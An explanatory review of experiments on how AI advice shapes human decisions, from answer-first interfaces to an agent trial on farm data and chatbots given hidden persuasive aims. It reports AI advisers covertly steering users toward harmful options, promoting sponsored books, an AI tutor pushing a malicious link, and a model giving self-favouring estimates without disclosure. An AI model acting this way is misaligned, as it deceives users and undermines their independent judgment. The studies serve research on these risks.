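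Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less than the chatbot did. Musso and Kappes found no such gap. The results may differ because Greubel and colleagues' chatbot was trying to persuade people. An AI can argue more persuasively than a person even if people give a plain recommendation from either one the same weight.

Shaw and Nave's results seem to contradict the finding on trust. In their first experiment, people who trusted AI more consulted the assistant more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so people who had relied on the assistant without knowing that it had misled them may have reported more trust as a result. The tasks also differed, since an investor can partly follow advice but a puzzle has a single answer. Trust probably matters in some settings, so the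 safer conclusion is that a person's stated distrust is weak evidence that they will reject bad advice.

High trust doesn't guarantee influence either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had people decide on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, with another person or not at all. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The average donation was about the same in all three groups. A decision about giving depends partly on values, which an adviser's facts may not change. Some conversations may also have led people to give more and others to give less, leaving the average about the same.

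### Making people answer first

If distrust and payment offer limited protection, another approach is to change when people see the AI's suggestion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, with "cognitive forcing functions", a medical term for devices that interrupt a quick judgment and make a person think. One version made people decide before they saw the suggestion. Others made them wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is a problem for companies that want customers to return.

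Later evidence on whether it helps to answer before seeing the AI's advice is mixed. Answering first barely helped the Italian radiologists. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues compared, people who answered first kept most of their right answers but also rejected most of the correct advice. When the AI is much better than the person, people can easily lose more by rejecting correct advice than they gain by keeping their own right answers. Musso and Kappes's participants also all made a first decision, and AI advice still influenced them.

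People who stick to their first answer may also become less confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which 440 people received recommendations, presented as coming from an AI, that disagreed with their own judgment. Their confidence fell, and it fell further among those who rejected the advice. In the film experiments, by contrast, AI more than doubled confidence, perhaps because most people had no firm answer for the AI to contradict. A person who correctly overrules an AI may therefore end up less sure than one who accepts its mistake.

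Answering first also helps people less when they know nothing about the subject. The experienced quiz players almost always took an AI's answer when they had no answer of their own or weren't confident in the one they had. Someone who doesn't know the colour of the turtle could record "I don't know" before seeing the AI's answer, and might then be more suspicious of that answer, but Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test this. An employer can use software that requires staff to answer first, as with the tool that checks a doctor's own decision, but nobody can make a person at home write down an answer before opening a chatbot.

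### Two possible answers, or a set of smaller questions

Designers can also have a chatbot show its two most likely answers instead of one fluent answer. Seeing an alternative might remind people that the chatbot could be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini on questions about general knowledge, science, long texts and whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The participants were online workers who had experience evaluating AI but were not experts in the subjects.

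On the full set of questions, the AI was right 69% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 50% of the time. The AI was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9% of questions. Even if people had known exactly when to overrule the AI, they could therefore have corrected only about three in ten of its errors.

They then tried two forms of help on the questions on which the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. In the other, the AI split each question into smaller ones, called subtasks, and asked people to answer those it was unsure about. The table gives the share of right answers on 122 questions.

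| | No help | Two AI answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 questions the AI got right | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| 76 questions the AI got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers helped significantly only where the AI was right. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, and participants did adopt one of the AI's suggestions on 61% of the questions it got wrong. But the suggestions caused no measurable harm on those questions, where accuracy was 5 points higher than without help, a difference that could be chance. Accuracy could not have fallen much, since fewer than one in five people had been right by themselves, and the second suggestion was sometimes correct.

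The second suggestion helped less than it could have because participants tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the other, even when the other was right. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on tedious questions, where people used them as a shortcut. On 15 questions, the majority was right without help but wrong after seeing two wrong suggestions. Showing a second suggestion therefore preserves the benefit of good advice, but it adds reading and still leaves people poor at spotting errors.

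The subtasks avoided the lopsided pattern only because they produced no significant gain on either set of questions. On questions the AI got right, people who answered subtasks did 25 points worse than people who saw the AI's two answers, so avoiding over-reliance this way meant losing most of the useful advice.

The cause of the difference is also unclear. Xu and colleagues attribute the result to people answering subtasks without seeing the model's answers, but they also describe an interface that displayed the AI's proposed answer to each subtask. Participants may have lacked only an answer to the whole question. They also no longer made the final decision, because GPT-5-mini combined their answers with its own. On average, it split a question into about nine subtasks and left fewer than two to people. This arrangement limits both the AI's influence on people and their ability to correct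 it.

Subtasks worked best when a question broke naturally into separate facts. On questions that required several searches, a majority vote was right 55% of the time with subtasks and 45% without help, though there were only 20 such questions. The method failed completely on the 17 questions about suspicious behaviour. In one, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

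## Data analysts working with an AI agent that leans one way

Researchers can count how often a radiologist or a quiz player repeats an AI's error when the question has a right answer. Many expert decisions can't be scored that way, because the evidence supports more than one reasonable answer. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts still make these decisions themselves when they hand the rest of the work to an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps by itself, such as writing and running code. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which was published in October 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

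### The farming cooperative

The participants were 50 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate the effects of a programme or treatment. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the members had joined the service, and the board had to decide whether to extend it to all farms or stop it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% but hadn't defined productivity.

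The analysts therefore had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) lists them in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The last column below gives an invented reason why the first option might show a larger gain.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Why the first might show a larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | Advised farmers spend more on fertiliser |
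| How to compare farms | Compare members of the service with other farms, adjusting for known differences | Compare how much each group changed over time | Better-run farms joined the service |
| Which farms to cover | Farms that joined | All members of the cooperative | Farms that expected to benefit joined first |
| How to weight farms | Count every farm equally | Give larger producers more weight | Small farms gain more from advice |

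For each analyst, a separate coin flip set which option the agent would favour on each of four choices, and a fifth flip set which final recommendation it would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, describes the agent's hidden instructions, which required it to argue honestly, leave the data unchanged and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. These rules made it different from an adviser told to promote a worse option.

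### How much the coin flips decided

Across the four analytical choices, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. An agent with no influence would have matched them about half the time, so some of that agreement is coincidence. On the trial's main measure, which removes the coincidence, analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

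If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flips determined 72% of the choices. The analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whichever option the agent favoured. The agent happened to favour the option they chose in half of those cases, or 14% of all choices, so 86% of all choices matched the option it favoured.

Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, and were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than analysts whose agent agreed with them. In the ten datasets where people answered before seeing advice, they gave up a correct answer only 20% of the time when the advice was wrong. The tasks were very different, but one likely reason for the gap is that the evidence in those datasets favoured the original answer, while the farm data didn't settle which option was better.

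Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. The trial had only 50 analysts, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

### From four choices to a recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The trial also did not establish that the agent could lead analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate (an effect of 23 points, p = 0.110).

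The board's threshold probably limited the direct effect, since an analyst who has estimated a gain of 7% can't easily recommend stopping the service. But that estimate depended on four choices that the agent had already influenced. Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service using only the agent's assigned preferences on those four choices. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They described this analysis as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect.

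A hypothetical calculation shows how this can happen. Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), another Chinese report. Suppose each first option in the table above adds 2 points over its alternative, and the gain with all four first options is 7.5%. Suppose also that the analyst has an 86% chance of following the agent on each choice.

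| First options chosen | Estimated gain | Probability if the agent favours every first option | Probability if it favours every second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5% | 55% | Under 1% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 36% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1% | 36% |
| 0 | −0.5% | Under 1% | 55% |

With the same farms and data, the estimate exceeds the board's threshold about nine times in ten in the first case and falls short of it about nine times in ten in the second. The agent never has to recommend keeping or dropping the service. A rule that let the AI help with the analysis but not comment on the final decision would therefore do little to keep that decision independent.

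### What the analysts noticed

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick also reports that none of them suspected that the agent's preferences had been set in advance, and that those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts.

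The 15% figure doesn't show that analysts were hiding the agent's role. People asked to justify a method tend to give reasons for it, and they might not mention a colleague who had suggested it either. Some overlap in the arguments was also likely, because textbooks give the same standard reasons for these methods. But a board reading the justifications would have had little sign that the analyst had mostly heard one side. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

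### Persuasion or deference

The analysts may have found the agent's arguments convincing, or they may have adopted its preferences without weighing them. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not settle which happened, and there are signs of both. On 39% of the choices, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks like deference. On 77% of the choices, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a side, so anchoring may also have contributed.

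The analysts who switched sides are better evidence of persuasion, although someone with only a slight preference might also switch to save time. Either persuasion or saving time could explain why analysts repeated the agent's arguments, because a person can accept a suggestion first and use the agent's reasons to defend it later.

The distinction between persuasion and deference matters more when a question has a right answer, because someone who weighs the arguments can reject the bad ones. In this trial there were good arguments for both options, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other one. Even an analyst who considered its case carefully could easily end up choosing the option it had been assigned by coin flip. Error independence has no meaning when neither option is an error, so only causal independence is relevant here, and an analyst can lose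 that through persuasion as well as deference.

Accepting the agent's preferred option can matter even when the analyst has no strong preference and both options are statistically sound, because one may be more useful to the client. A cooperative whose members are short of cash may care more about yield per unit of cost than yield per hectare, and the analyst could have asked the board which measure it meant. The influence is also hard to detect afterwards. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who looks only for mistakes won't find it, because neither option is a mistake.

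### An instructed preference and one task

An ordinary agent would probably influence the same analysts less than the trial's agent did, because the trial's agent was told to take a side. An ordinary agent might present both options, at least when asked. It might also choose one without mentioning the other, and the trial didn't test how often analysts would notice.

All the results come from one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and someone who had worked with cooperatives for years would probably have firmer views on how to measure productivity. Almost a third of the analysts had at most two years' professional experience in analysis, although headlines described the group as top experts.

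Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register such plans so that they can't choose the analysis that gives the most striking result. An effect of 72 points is unlikely to depend on that choice, but a borderline result such as the 17-point effect could. Anthropic was also testing its own product, though the main finding is unfavourable to it.

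### Fewer serious flaws with the agent

Analysts who used the agent also seem to have produced sounder work. IT之家 reports that 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 55% of those done without AI. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it.

According to 新智元, 50 of the 61 recruited analysts used the agent and 11 worked without AI, so the percentages correspond to about three flawed analyses out of 50 and six out of 11. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the analysts chose whether to use the agent, and those who declined may have differed in skill or effort. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the agent.

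An agent could well reduce serious flaws in an analysis while deciding most of the judgment calls. It can correct a coding error that any competent analyst would recognise, then recommend one of two sound methods in the same session. A client might reasonably prefer a sound analysis shaped by the agent's leaning to a flawed one shaped by the analyst's.

### Twenty professionals thinking aloud

An agent can also introduce serious flaws, and catching them takes time. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while working with a coding agent. The participants were five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company.

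The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute. When simply given the task, the agent tended to build this substitute from the same variables it then used to make predictions. For example, it might label everyone with short working hours as a leaver and then "predict" leaving from working hours. Such a model can report an accuracy of 90% or more and reveal nothing about who will really leave. Unlike the choices in the farm trial, this is plainly an error, and it appeared in 11 of the 15 notebooks that presented a trained model. (A notebook is a document that combines code, results and explanation.)

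Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts, based on their self-rated data-science experience and confidence. Two experts recognised the circular reasoning in their model, while none of the novices did. On questions about the data and how their model worked, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%, but three experts scored zero. One low-scoring expert had handed the whole task to several sub-agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

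The seven participants who understood their work best completed only 30% of the required output on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven who were scored. Ma and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between understanding the work and finishing it. The time limit probably made the trade-off worse, since job applicants had several days for the same task. The participants also chose how to work. Those who hadn't reached a stage weren't marked on it, which may have raised the scores of some who had built little.

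Participants who had reported more trust in AI beforehand were more confident in the result (a rank correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. The study included only 20 people from one company, so it can suggest explanations but is weak evidence for them.

Expertise gave some protection here, but research experience didn't reliably protect people in the farm trial. This may be because expertise helps people recognise that a circular model is wrong but doesn't help them choose between two sound options. Expertise also doesn't stop a first suggestion from influencing people. One data scientist answered every question about the work correctly but completed only an eighth of it, and said of generating ideas, "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it."

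### The same default for many analysts

In the farm trial, coin flips determined the preferences of each analyst's agent, so no option gained an advantage across the whole group. An ordinary model may favour the same options for everyone. Without an assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

Suppose 100 teams analyse the farm data separately. If they choose evenly between the options, about six teams will make any particular combination of the four analytical choices. If all of them use the same agent and follow its default on 86% of choices, about 55 will make the same four choices. The board might take this agreement as strong evidence, although much of it comes from the shared agent. The board would also lose a useful warning, because disagreement between independent analysts shows how much a result depends on their choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues raise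 the same concern about research into AI safety, where a model's preferences could influence the work meant to check such models.

The problem's reach depends on how many analysts use the same tools. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 researchers in February and March, in which 20% used coding agents more than once a week. Use was already high in some fields, at 39% among economists. Of the frequent users, 86% used Claude Code and 31% used its main rival, Codex. The survey recruited people for a study that offered Claude accounts, so it may exaggerate Claude's share.

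Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should ask for the analyst's view first or present the best argument for each option. Neither is certain to work. Analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, and online workers who saw two possible answers from a chatbot tended to anchor on the first. Turner would instruct the agent to make each choice explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Turner also wants to be able to explain how the conclusions would change under the alternatives. An agent makes that fairly easy. Four choices with two options each give only 16 combinations, so the agent could run them all and show the board how many estimates exceed the threshold.

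## Advisers and writing assistants with a hidden aim

An adviser with a hidden aim, such as selling a product or spreading an opinion, may back a bad suggestion with whatever reasons are most likely to persuade the person. In most of the cases so far, the wrong suggestions were accidents, or experimenters planted them among helpful ones. Even the agent in the farm trial, which favoured randomly assigned options, argued honestly.

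### An adviser that scored points for bad choices

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people discuss decisions with one of three advisers, all running on GPT-4o. Each participant got three scenarios, either about money (choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss drug or an online clothes shop) or about feelings (low self-esteem, a quarrel with a friend, criticism at work). Each scenario described an imaginary user's needs and gave four options, one written to be the best and three written to be harmful. In the money scenarios, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one over the user's budget, and a cheap one with a costly subscription.

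Participants rated the options, chatted with an adviser for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. The neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user. The second adviser had a hidden score to maximise, which gave 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best. The third had the same score to maximise and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

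The journal *PNAS* published the study in September 2026. The percentages of participants who found each adviser helpful come from a commentary on the *PNAS* version, Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: odds of rating the promoted option above the best one, relative to neutral | 1 | 5.24 | 7.96 |
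| Money: called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Feelings: odds of rating the promoted option above the best one, relative to neutral | 1 | 5.52 | 5.71 |
| Feelings: called the adviser helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |

Preferences shifted towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in the money scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Similar odds ratios can produce different shifts, depending on how many people would have preferred the worse option anyway. For example, multiplying the odds by 5.5 raises a share of 20% to 58%, but a share of 6% only to 26%.

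In the emotional scenarios, people were almost as likely to call the second adviser helpful as the neutral one, so a company that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction would have had little reason to suspect a problem. But some participants said, unprompted, that the adviser might have an ulterior motive.

The tactics had no clear additional effect, so Sabour and colleagues conclude that manipulation doesn't require expertise. However, their second adviser wasn't all that simple, because it had the participant's personality profile and instructions to consider the associated vulnerabilities.

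A larger experiment by Google DeepMind gives the conclusion some support. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, and the rest read one-sided information cards. One version of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other had instructions not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, the version told to manipulate used such tactics in 30.3% of its responses and the other in 8.8%, but the two changed people's beliefs about equally often, and more often than the cards did. The results were weaker for health supplements, where the version without instructed tactics was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had.

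Participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment made hypothetical choices for an imaginary user, so a bad choice did not affect them. The experiment also had no group without an adviser, so part of the gap between the groups may come from the neutral adviser's good advice.

### The same chatbot with opposite instructions

The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues had real payoffs and a group without advice, in which 64% chose the better fund. With the chatbot, 87% chose the better fund when it promoted that fund, and 34% did when it promoted the other one. When the researchers asked the chatbot neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. The 29 percentage points of error that its advice added therefore came from its instructions, and an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected them.

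These results bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In a small additional test, the chatbot had a smaller lead over professional financial advisers than over lay advisers. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to low-stakes tests applies here, because the published fees and returns imply that the worse fund cost participants less than 10 pence on average. Someone investing their savings would have far more reason to check the advice.

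### Sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a possible remedy, a label on promoted products, with 2,012 regular e-book readers who each chose a book to receive. The researchers made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Participants used a search page or one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
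|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot had instructions to persuade.

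The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled group finished, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. The warning and labels may have had a modest benefit, but more than half of the people who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book.

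The transcripts suggest why labels have so little effect. The chatbots praised sponsored books and described the others briefly and flatly, or with added caveats. Choosing a sponsored book was more strongly associated with these weaker descriptions of the alternatives than with the praise. A reader wary of a sales pitch may check the sponsored book and find nothing wrong with it, without noticing that the chatbot has undersold a better one.

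When the chatbot persuaded participants to choose a sponsored book, their decisions lost causal independence, but the experiment doesn't show that they ended up with worse books. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those who had been persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

People who ask a chatbot which book to choose know they are getting advice, but this is less obvious with autocomplete, because it suggests the next few words of a sentence they are already writing. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some participants an assistant, based on the early language model GPT-3, that they had set to argue for one side.

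Independent judges then rated the opinions in the posts. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), people who used the assistant were twice as likely to write a post agreeing with it, and most didn't notice its bias. The views they reported in a survey afterwards had also moved in the direction of that bias.

Some of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Participants' views again moved towards the AI's position (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*). The shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. It was larger than the shift among people who read similar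 suggestions as fixed text, so reading one-sided arguments can't explain all of it. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift.

About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, yet their views shifted too. Reading the suggestions seems to have been enough to influence them. The usual measures of reliance would miss this effect because they count only the advice people accept. Both teams surveyed people soon after they wrote, so the change may have faded later.

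### Random and directed errors

An AI's errors are random if they point in no consistent direction, and directed if they lean towards one outcome. The difference has a large effect on what happens across many users. Suppose each person gives the advice a weight w, the advice has a constant slant b, and it also has independent random errors with standard deviation s. Across n people:

average shift in people's estimates = w × b, give or take about w × s / √n

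If 10,000 homeowners ask an AI what their houses are worth and give its answer a weight of 0.5, random errors with a standard deviation of €20,000 shift a typical owner's estimate by about €10,000. Some estimates go up and others down, so the average shifts by only about €100. But if every valuation is €20,000 too high, the average rises by €10,000, however many people ask. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the same concern about public opinion if many people write with the same biased model.

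Accidental errors cancel out only on average. A patient who gets too high a dose is no better off because someone else got too low a dose. The errors may not cancel even on average when many people ask the same question and the model gives them all the same wrong answer.

Directed errors may also be harder to catch. Suppose people would reject three bad options 90%, 60% and 20% of the time. If an adviser picks among them at random, people accept its bad option about 43% of the time. An adviser that aims to get any one of them accepted, and can predict how people will react, always picks the third and succeeds 80% of the time. A pass-through rate measured on accidental errors could therefore be far too low for an adviser with an aim.

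A consistent slant can also build up within one person. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment by Glickman and Sharot in which people judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI that leaned one way. They switched in about a third of the cases where the AI's answer differed from theirs, and their own judgments became more biased as they worked with it. Asking people to answer before seeing the AI's advice may therefore protect them less over time, because earlier advice can already have influenced their first answer.

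People can, however, correct for directed error if they know its direction and size. A homeowner who knows that the AI always overvalues homes by €20,000 can subtract that amount. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper, Egorov and Sonin (2026) find that people who expect a slant can filter out its predictable part, but still learn less than they would from an unbiased adviser. People who underestimate the slant are misled.

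This helps explain why telling the fund investors that the bank had an interest in their choice made no difference. They didn't know which fund the bank wanted them to choose, so they couldn't tell which way to adjust their choice. The book labels showed which items were promoted, but not how much the chatbot had exaggerated.

### Whether a model's dispositions matter less when it only advises

Human choice weakens the effect of a model's aim. If the fund chatbot had chosen for people and always followed its instructions, reversing those instructions would have changed the share who got the better fund by 100 percentage points. When people made the choice, the change was 53 points, about half as large. That is still far too large to treat the model's aim as a secondary matter. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, about two in three people chose it, compared with just over one in three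 without advice.

Researchers gave these models their aims, and a company that sells advertising could give an ordinary assistant similar ones. Models can also give biased answers without being told to, as Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) report in *Value leakage*. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. The model gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose the influence.

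It is disputed how far this reflects Claude's preference for its maker. A reader who reanalysed the data found that the gap varied about fivefold across three wordings of the question, and that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave its lowest estimate for Anthropic. Betley and colleagues reply that Gemini openly took the companies' circumstances into account, and that Claude leaned the same way on other, less ambiguous tasks. They accept that many of the biases they found are small.

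Even a small slant can shift an average across millions of users, and an individual has little chance of filtering it out. Betley and colleagues detected the slant by repeating a question many times and changing only the company's name. Someone who asks once sees only one plausible probability, so finding this kind of error requires testing the model itself, however careful its users are. For shopping assistants, Salvi and colleagues suggest independently auditing the hidden instructions and separating product recommendations from promotion.

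### One adviser and a short conversation

The experiments on chatbots gave people little chance to get a second opinion. Sabour and colleagues used products with no brand names to look up, Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to search the web, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't let theirs leave the browser window. A real buyer can read reviews or ask a friend, which would probably reduce the adviser's influence. A second chatbot would help less if it ran on the same model or had the same sponsor.

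The sessions were also short, with a median of 11 minutes in the book experiment and 14 in the fund experiment. Over months, people might come to trust a chatbot more, or bad purchases might teach them to trust it less. But they can learn only from mistakes they discover. An unexpected subscription charge appears on a bank statement, while an investor who pays slightly higher fees may never compare the result with the fund they turned down.
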